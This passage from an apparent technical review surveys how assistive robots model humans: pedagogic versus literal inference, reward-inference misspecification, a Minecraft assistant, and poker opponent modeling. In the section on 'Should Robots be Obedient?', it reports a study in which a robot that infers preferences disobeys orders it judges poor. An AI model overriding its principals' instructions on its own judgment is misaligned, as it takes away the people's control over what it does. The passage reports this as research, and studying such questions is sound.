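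The pedagogic assumption can help far more than this when it is right. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulated a human and a robot cooking one of four recipes, with only the human knowing which. The human was Boltzmann-rational and took the robot's current beliefs into account, and the robot interpreted each action on that assumption. In a simpler case with two recipes, the human wanted soup but the robot expected salad. The human waited for a turn, and the robot inferred soup because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

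With four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal robot and a human who ignored the robot's beliefs. At β = 1, where the human's choices are much noisier, the figures were 29 and 24 percent. Each robot worked with exactly the kind of human it assumed, so these results don't show what happens when the assumption is wrong. The comparison also changes both the human and the robot, so some of the gain may come from the human's teaching rather than the robot's interpretation of it.

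Another difficulty, Fisac and colleagues point out, is that a teacher and a learner can settle on different conventions. If a human can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, matching the colors is the obvious code, but the opposite code works equally well if the human and the robot both use it. A pedagogic robot therefore needs to know both that the person is teaching and which code they are using.

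### What the ranking theorem proves

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always rank in the same order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is a best response to H₁

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is a best response to H₀

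The argument holds for any game with a shared payoff, even if the humans are quite irrational. The only requirement is that the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human, and Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is more robust. However, the two pairs contain different humans, and a designer can choose only the robot. To choose well, the designer needs to know how much each robot loses when its assumption is wrong, compared with the other robot paired with the same person. This loss is U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) for the literal robot and U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) for the pedagogic robot. The theorem shows that neither loss is negative, but not which is larger.

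The table gives three cases that satisfy the theorem. The first two are the shortcut example with different savings, and the third uses payoffs invented to make the point as strongly as possible.

| | Shortcut saves 6 | Shortcut saves 4 | Invented payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
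| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Literal robot's loss with a pedagogic human | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Pedagogic robot's loss with a literal human | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Share of pedagogic people at which the robots tie | 60% | 33% | 1.2% |

If a share q of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff when q times the literal robot's loss exceeds (1 − q) times the pedagogic robot's loss. With the invented payoffs, this means 8q > 0.1(1 − q), which holds once about 1.2 percent of people are pedagogic. If the shortcut's value is reduced from 6 to 4, the pedagogic robot's loss becomes the larger of the two.

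For a designer who cares only about the worst case, the theorem settles the choice in favor of the literal robot. Its lowest payoff, U(H₀, R₀), is at least as high as the pedagogic robot's, U(H₀, R₁). A designer who minimizes the largest regret would instead choose the pedagogic robot in the second and third cases. The choice depends on the criterion and on which partners appear, as it does for the prisoner's dilemma policies of Villin and colleagues.

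A robot also doesn't have to commit to one assumption. In the grass example, a robot that thinks the person is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic gives "allowed" a probability of 0.2 after the person walks on the pavement. That is high enough to make asking worthwhile if the shortcut saves 6. The robot would stop asking only if it thought the person was more than 60 percent likely to be pedagogic, which matches the tie in the table. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, object to assuming that everyone uses the same fixed strategy and propose that robots infer how each person teaches and learns.

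### Demonstrations from real people

To test the theorem, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants knew which colors were safe and earned two cents per point. Those in the literal condition were paid only for their own points. Those in the pedagogic condition were told that another person would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that this learner's points would be added to their bonus. The pedagogic group was more likely than the literal group to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles.

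Both robots started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated them after every step, and guessed the most probable one. When simulated humans followed the models exactly, the pedagogic robot was better at learning from pedagogic demonstrations, as the theorem requires.

The pedagogic robot's advantage in simulation did not carry over to real people, even though the parameters of its teaching model had been chosen to match those people's demonstrations. It did significantly worse with people in the literal condition than the literal robot did with people in the pedagogic condition, which agrees with the theorem. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

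One possible explanation is that some people who were asked to teach didn't. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those in the pedagogic condition. If the conditions were equal in size, 70 percent is 21 people out of 30, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to five sixths. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 percent of people followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

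In another model, everyone switches between the two styles from step to step. An even mixture fit the whole group best, and the pedagogic robot was still 97 percent accurate with simulated people who behaved this way. When each simulated person had their own mixture, estimated from a real participant, accuracy again fell to 90 percent. Testing the robot on average behavior therefore overstated its accuracy with a varied group.

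Neither simulation accounts for the result with real people. At 90 percent, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more. Milli and Dragan do not identify these departures. One possibility is that participants thought they were teaching another person, who might draw different conclusions from a loop over safe tiles than the model's literal robot would. Participants also never saw what either robot had inferred, so they could not adjust their teaching.

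Giving the pedagogic robot the mixture as its partner model did not help either, although the mixture predicted people's actions much better. Mixing even 1 percent of one style into the other gave a far better fit than either style alone. This is probably because a pure model sometimes assigns a tiny probability to an action a person takes, and mixing in a little of the other style removes these extreme errors. Removing them can greatly improve a prediction score without making the robot much better at inferring which tiles are safe.

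### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan give a small example of two models in which the better predictor is worse at inferring the goal. To make it concrete, suppose that a person wants either tea or coffee, and that an assistant sees them reach for a teapot, a kettle or a coffee grinder. There are nine observations. When the person wanted tea, they reached for the teapot twice and the kettle once. When they wanted coffee, they reached for the kettle twice and the grinder four times. The two models agree about tea and disagree about coffee:

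| | Teapot | Kettle | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all nine actions, given what the person wanted each time. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model 2, so it is four times as high for model 1.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that the assistant gives to all nine true goals after seeing the actions, starting from equal odds on tea and coffee. The teapot and the grinder identify the goal under both models, so only the three kettle observations matter. Model 1 treats the kettle as uninformative and gives each true goal a probability of 1/2, so its likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives tea 1/3 and coffee 2/3. Tea was the true goal once and coffee twice, so its likelihood is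 (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is better than Model 1's. The paper misprints the exponent as 3 instead of 2, which would give about 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly but scores lower because the assistant starts by assuming that tea and coffee are equally common, when the person wanted coffee in six of the nine cases. Model 2's error happens to compensate for that assumption. If the assistant started with 1/3 for tea and 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would score 4/27, or about 0.148, and model 2 only 16/125, or 0.128. The example is valid, but its result comes from two errors canceling and doesn't show a general drawback of accurate models.

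A better predictor can also fail to help when the starting belief is right. A model's prediction score improves with every regularity in behavior it captures, including those unrelated to the goal, but inferring the goal depends only on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. For example, a model that learns which hand a person uses will predict their movements better but will be no better at inferring whether they want tea or coffee. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for inference, but note that this is much harder to compute because every update involves all possible goals.

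### A fitted model that helped real people

The examples so far have only a few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, because the blueprint specifies a block type for every position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the blueprint were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves from everything that has happened so far. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the network learns from the results.

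This method still needs a simulated human to train with. The researchers built eight. Two were near-optimal, and one of these approximated a Boltzmann-rational builder. Three were clones, one fitted to recordings of people building alone, one to recordings of people building with an experienced player as assistant, and one to both. The other three added planning to the clones. All the recordings came from just 18 sessions with five people.

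The researchers trained their final assistant with the hybrid fitted to all the recordings, a simulated human that had built nearly as much of a house as real people did. The simulated human averaged 245 block placements and removals per house when working alone and 179 with the assistant's help. The assistant built about 26 percent of the house, while an assistant that imitated the experienced player built about 3 percent.

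Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

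The partner model here was certainly wrong in detail, since it came from five other people, but the assistant still helped. One likely reason is that most mistakes in this task are minor and easy to undo. A misplaced block loses a point and takes a moment to remove, and the assistant learns something about the blueprint from the removal. The pedagogic robot in the grass example could not recover this way because it had already ruled out the truth.

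No participant in the human study worked with an assistant trained on a near-optimal builder, so the study does not directly compare that assumption with a fitted model. The evidence that such assistants are worse comes from tests with eight simulated humans. Six of these were clones or built on clones, so the tests probably favored assistants that had trained with clones. The near-optimal builders were also unrealistically fast, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. An assistant trained with such a fast builder has little time to learn how to help a slow one.

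Laidlaw and colleagues assume the human follows a fixed policy. The policy may depend on what has happened so far, but it does not involve reasoning about the assistant's beliefs, so any teaching has to come from the recordings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also assumes a fixed user policy, and its assistant can ask clarifying questions in conversation. To make its tests more realistic, it gives the assistant a different user model from the one that drives the simulated user.

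### What recent theory assumes about the human

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot on the grounds that a literal robot can leave a person unable to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs two blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the human wants the first shape, they have to place a block at the side, but a literal human who wants the second shape might do that too. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

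2b / (1 + b)

The grass example uses the same formula, with b = 1/2 giving a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. When b is below 1/3, the formula gives less than 1/2, so the literal robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot assigns probability 1 to their wanting the second shape. A human who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it, even if the robot models them as perfectly rational.

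The pedagogic robot expects that a human who wants the second shape will start on top, since this takes no extra effort and avoids confusion. So it takes a block at the side as a sure sign of the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling takes no extra effort, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result. The calculation is no harder than planning with a known goal.

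They respond to the concern about robustness by arguing that a pedagogic robot gives people more control whether or not its model is accurate. This is true for someone who knows the code, because they can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. But a literal human, who doesn't know the code, will start at the side half the time when they want the second shape, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape where the literal robot would have built the right one. With the paper's rewards of +1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one, and b below 1/3, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff only if the share of people who signal exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is 50 percent when b is 0.2 and about 98 percent when b is 0.01.

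The proof also assumes a perfectly rational human, who acts on any advantage, however small. When b is 0.01 and the noise level is the one the paper uses for the robot in its graphs, a human who wants the second shape gains only about 0.017 points out of a possible 2 by starting on top. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10 would start on top just 54 percent of the time. The paper tests its method only on the block example, without human participants.

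In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human and the assistant develop a shared code through experience. The game has many rounds, and the human's goal may change from one round to the next. The human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant needs no model of the human. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the human might take, and each algorithm gradually learns which response to that action earns the most reward.

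Over enough rounds, the pair earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. If the human and assistant agree in advance on how sequences of human actions will encode policies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as about √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

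These guarantees require the human to follow a prescribed algorithm as well. In each round, the human has to calculate a good pair of policies, one for each side, from all the past goals, and then follow their own half. They must also change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The goals can change over time but cannot depend on what the assistant has done, so the guarantees don't cover a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant's help. Learning provably faces fundamental limits when goals do depend on the assistant's past actions.

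## Inferring goals through a wrong model of human behavior

In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees how much reward each of its responses earns. Most robots never see the reward, so they have to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The usual method is maximum likelihood. Suppose someone chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla 90 times out of 100, and let θ be the extra reward they get from chocolate. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 puts the probability of choosing chocolate at 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is ln 9, or about 2.2. In general, for recorded situations s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the estimate is

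θ̂ = the θ that maximizes Σₜ log M(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where M is the partner model, which now takes the goal θ as an input.

If the person's true θ is 2, the model predicts that they will choose chocolate 88 percent of the time. If habit raises the actual rate to 90 percent, the learner mistakes the habit for a stronger preference and overestimates θ by 0.2. This small error in the model has a small effect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error can also have a very large effect, and gives a condition that rules this out.

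### Small errors that reverse the conclusion

The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any recorded data, any model, and any positive number ε, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose policy has a KL divergence of less than ε from the model in every situation and for every possible goal. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the maximum that the range of θ allows.

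In their example, a person picks a single number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees one choice, at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in the top trillionth of the range, where the observed choice lies. They would still do so only about 0.06 percent of the time, and the KL divergence between their actual behavior and the model's prediction would be about 0.01. Someone who knew about this quirk would conclude from the same observation that θ is near 0.

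The person in this proof is tailored to the data, and Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The person's probability density peaks at the observed number, but they would pick from that interval only about six times in 10,000. If the learner saw 10,000 choices from the same person, about 9,994 of them would indicate a low θ, and its estimate would be almost right.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan had already used the same device against Bayesian inference, which updates a probability for each possible θ instead of picking the best one, in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013). In their example, a learner estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from one observation at 1/2. Two models are identical except that the second has a narrow gap around 1/2 whenever θ is below 0.999. The narrower the gap, the closer the models are. But the observation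 falls in the gap, so the second model makes it almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. The first model therefore leads to an estimate of 1/2, and the second to an estimate close to 1.

Bayesian inference is robust to small errors in the model when there are finitely many possible outcomes. For example, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the trick coin is about 0.91 if the other coins are fair and about 0.93 if they land heads 49 percent of the time. A robot that only has to interpret left and right turns benefits from this robustness, but one that interprets steering angles may not, because angles vary continuously.

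More data can make the problem worse if the errors all point the same way. In another of their examples, the admissible assumptions allow an estimate of at most 0.5 before any data arrive. If the models' probabilities for each observation can differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 1.1, this maximum rises to 1/(1 + 1.1^(−2n)) after n observations, which is 0.87 after 10 and more than 0.999 after 50. This is a worst case, but a person with a consistent bias comes closer to it than one who makes random mistakes.

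### A condition that keeps errors in proportion

The positive result of Hong and colleagues requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The expected squared error then satisfies

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between person and model)

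where the average is over the situations the person actually encounters.

With plentiful data, maximum likelihood picks the θ̂ that minimizes the average KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model's prediction. At the true θ, this divergence is the model's error, and at θ̂ it cannot be below zero. Log-concavity makes the divergence at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ)² higher at θ than at θ̂, so this quantity cannot exceed the model's error. In this limit only the model has to be log-concave, which helps because a designer can check this property for the model but not for the person.

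Hong and colleagues also explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate, raising its reward should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, an action that loses appeal as θ rises must not regain it as θ rises further. They found a simple exception to this natural-sounding rule on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is best if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. This would happen if going up led to a choice between prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, while another route was worth 6.

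The size of c matters as much as the condition itself. In the ice cream example, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing chocolate. If θ ranges from −3 to 3, c is about 0.045 and the multiplier 2/c is about 44. The KL divergence between 88 and 90 percent is about 0.0018, so the bound on the squared error is 0.08, and the actual value is 0.04. If θ ranges from −10 to 10, the multiplier is about 44,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful, because people who almost always make the same choice reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

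Two corollaries bound the KL divergence for particular biases. They use a discount factor γ, which means that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If a person has false beliefs about what their actions will do, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total error in the probabilities they assign to an action's outcomes. For a short-sighted person, whose discount factor is lower than the model assumes, the difference between the two factors replaces Δ, and (1 − γ)² becomes the product of the two values of 1 − γ. These bounds are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, as in the paper's gridworlds, the first bound is 75,000Δ.

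The errors in the experiments were much smaller. In three gridworlds, simulated people could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer goal worth 1. Their moves went astray 30 percent of the time. Some of these people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed they were all noisily optimal. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their thrust or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

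The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and cloned a single policy from their combined games. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad off to the side. The researchers treated the clone as the true human and gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot to the clone. The inferred position became more accurate as they did so. This is encouraging, but every model in between mixed the near-optimal pilot with the true human, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model is wrong in some other way, such as a clone of ten different people.

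A small error in θ can still cause a large loss in performance. If the inferred position of the pad is off by 5 percent of the screen's width, the squared error is only 0.0025, but a lander that aims for the inferred center will miss any pad narrower than a tenth of the screen. The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying the person is to use it in new environments. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements about the reward, so they cannot bound the loss without knowing where the robot will use the inferred reward.

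### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge the inferred reward by the decisions it leads to. Their strict test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a weaker test requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. They assume unlimited data and, in their main results, allow any reward function.

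A model that assumes perfect optimality fails both tests if it is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann-rational model passes the strict test if its only error is in β. For example, a reward difference of 2 with β = 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 1 with β = 2, so a wrong β changes the size of the inferred differences but not their order. The Boltzmann model passes the weaker test for anyone who, in every situation, takes each action at least occasionally but the best ones most often.

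The result is relevant to the fixed β in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If β is wrong by the same factor for everyone, the fitted reward still ranks a language model's outputs correctly, but its scale is wrong. This matters if developers weigh the reward against a penalty. The result doesn't cover groups in which some people choose more carefully than others.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong the inferred reward can be. The distance they define between two reward functions is 0 if they rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They object to squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, because it can be arbitrarily small between a reward function and its exact opposite if all the rewards are near zero.

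They prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the person's policy differs even slightly from the prediction. In the ice cream example, someone with θ = 0.01 chooses chocolate 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with θ = −0.01 chooses it 49.75 percent, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. This mistake is harmless if the person hardly cares which flavor they get, but it could be serious if their choices are nearly random because the task is difficult.

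Errors in the assumed discount factor are a greater concern. Suppose a person can walk straight home or stop at a café first, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.99. Adding 980 points to the reward for walking to the café and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for walking home from there makes no difference at a factor of 0.98, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. The learner's model therefore fits the person's behavior equally well with or without these changes. At the person's factor of 0.99, however, they make the café route 10 points worse, and larger changes would have a larger effect. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the two factors are, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than a distance of 0.5 to the person's true reward.

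They prove the same for errors about the effects of actions, with an example on a slippery grid. For illustration, suppose that trying to move right leads straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person on this grid would behave the same way under either. But a robot that never slips would earn 1 for moving right under the first function and lose 1 under the second.

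This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' corollaries, in which a small error about discounting or dynamics has a limited effect. The results differ because the learners consider different reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so the learner could not add 980 points in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions can help. If only a single kind of move can earn a reward, for example, a wrong discount factor does no harm, but the designer then has to be right about the restriction.

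### The cost of assuming near-optimality

The simulations in *Human irrationality* are evidence that the Boltzmann model is not a safe fallback for a designer who doubts a detailed model. The researchers gave simulated people various biases in small random tasks with 64 possible reward functions, and measured the learner's log loss for the true reward.

Biases often did no harm if the learner modeled them correctly, and some degree of all but one kind made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward they had, so the learner's log loss was 1.38, almost the same as the 1.39 it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook when they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

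When the learner instead assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences became much worse. This wrong assumption affected the inferences far more than which bias the person had, and in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behavior.

The researchers illustrate this with a short-sighted person on a grid, who walks to a nearby prize because a better one is too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner treats this as evidence that the nearby prize is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Suppose the nearby prize is worth 1 and the distant one 4, and the learner initially gives equal probability to these values and to the reverse. Ignoring the cost of walking, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a person only a 0.047 probability of choosing the prize worth 1. After the learner observes the person's choice, its probability for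 the true values therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.047. With β = 10, the value used in the study, it falls to about one in ten trillion. A learner that correctly modeled the person as short-sighted would stay at 0.5, because such a person would take the nearby prize either way.

The Boltzmann model allows for suboptimal actions, but that doesn't help here because it still assumes that people take the best action most often. A lower β would have made the learner less confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

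The learner could avoid most of the damage without an exact model. In many cases, it still inferred goals much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, or when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor. However, all the people in these tests were simulated, and each had a single bias of a known kind. Real people have several biases at once, and a designer may not know which ones matter.

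### Goals and options the robot has not considered

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, and the robot infers the weights from the orders. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives poor orders, the best robot disobeys some orders and earns more reward for the person than a robot that always obeys.

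A robot that uses maximum likelihood makes the same decisions even if its β is wrong. The probability of an order depends on β and the weights only through their product, so a robot that assumes half the true β infers weights twice as large, and the same action remains best. The robot that is optimal with a perfect model is less robust to this error. It averages over all possible weights, starting from a prior, and its β determines how much the orders count relative to that prior, so a wrong β can change its decisions.

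Neither method can infer a preference for something the robot doesn't represent. In simulations, maximum-likelihood robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the right ones, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward too many features rather than too few.

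They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the weights it infers from each order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. They almost always should. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise.

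*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect when the goals a robot considers leave out the person's actual goal. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it will carry cups close to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. The robot infers β together with the goal. If β is low for every goal, none of them explains the push well, and the robot can give the push less weight. The method can fail if a wrong goal happens to explain the push fairly well, because the robot then mistakes the remaining error for noise. This is more likely when the robot considers many goals, so adding features, as Milli and colleagues recommend, can make a missing feature harder to notice.

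A robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

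Some errors of this kind cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, then swapping the real set with the one the robot assumes turns any loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. The robot does worst when the person's choice is the worst of all the options it thinks they had, because it then infers the opposite of what they want.

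This can happen only if the person didn't have the best option and the robot overlooks some of the options they did have. In simulations with these conditions, the average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could have chosen. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that people have many options. But in a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered stopping elsewhere. The loss was 0.67 even though the robot's list included all of the person's options.

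## Poker programs that exploit a model of their opponent

A poker program only has to predict what its opponent will do. The opponent's goal is already known, because both players are trying to win the same chips. In most of these experiments the opponent is another program whose strategy never changes, so researchers can model it by counting its actions over millions of hands, and then measure how much a program loses when its model is wrong.

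Poker also has a good policy that needs no model of the opponent. Any two-player game where one side's win is the other side's loss has a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, called a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows their policy from the pair averages at least the game's value whatever the opponent does, though they may win little from a weak opponent. An equilibrium program can therefore serve as R₀, the baseline policy for measuring the modeling gain.

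### Best responses to a counted model

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) tested this in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. It measured winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 per hand.

Their first method, frequentist best response, starts by recording the opponent over about 5 million hands with all the cards visible. The opponent plays these hands against a simple program that calls and raises at random but never folds, which leads to a wide range of situations. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so the researchers group similar hands together, which reduces the number to about 6 billion. In each remaining state, they count how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, and use these frequencies as the model's probabilities. Where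 they have no observations, they assume the opponent calls. They then compute the best response to this model in the simplified game.

They built responses to seven programs in this way. Each response beat its intended opponent, by between 33 and 2,170 millibets per hand. Each also played the other six programs and CFR5, a program that plays an approximate equilibrium. Averaged over all eight programs, the responses scored between −148 and +3 millibets per hand, while CFR5 scored +56.

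Responses lost money in 42 of the 49 pairings with opponents they were not built for. The response to a very weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 but lost 701 to A80, a similarly weak program, which is almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. A80 played the same fixed policy against everyone, so it was not adapting to its opponent. The response to A60 happened to do badly against that policy.

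### Two programs that were almost the same

Most of those models were wrong by a lot, since they described a different program altogether. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were much more alike. The same algorithm had produced both from the same simplified game, and they differed only in how many iterations it had run. Using the model of one against the other therefore gives a measurement of a slight error:

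| Millibets per hand | Against S1239 | Against S1399 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the right model | 106 | 118 |
| Response to the twin's model | 75 | 91 |
| Equilibrium program | 70 | 68 |
| Modeling gain | 36 | 50 |
| Mismatch loss | 31 | 27 |
| Share of the gain lost | 86% | 54% |

Using the twin's model still beat equilibrium play in both cases, the only two of the 49 pairings in which a response to the wrong program did so. But the advantage against S1239 was only 5 millibets, and each score is accurate to about 2 millibets, so the loss could be anywhere from about three quarters of the gain to nearly all of it.

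Johanson and colleagues do not report how far apart the twins' action probabilities were, so the table doesn't show how large an error must be to halve the gain. The result is also compatible with the earlier proof that the loss goes to zero as the error does.

The gain was small here because both programs were close to equilibrium. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 36 percent of the time and the other two moves 32 percent each. The best response is always to play paper, which earns 0.04 per game if a win is worth 1. If the opponent really plays scissors 36 percent of the time and rock 32 percent, this error of four percentage points turns the gain into an equal loss. Against an opponent who plays rock 76 percent of the time, moving four points from rock to scissors would make little difference, and paper would still be the best choice.

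*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) found the same pattern in a neural network trained to predict and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against twelve opponents it had not met in training, the network earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play. About two thirds of the total gain came from the weakest opponent. The network did worse than equilibrium play against the three opponents closest to equilibrium, although one of these differences was within the margin of error. Its largest shortfall, 0.171 big blinds per hand, was against an opponent that called slightly too often, probably because the network bluffed too much.

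### Letting the opponent depart from the model

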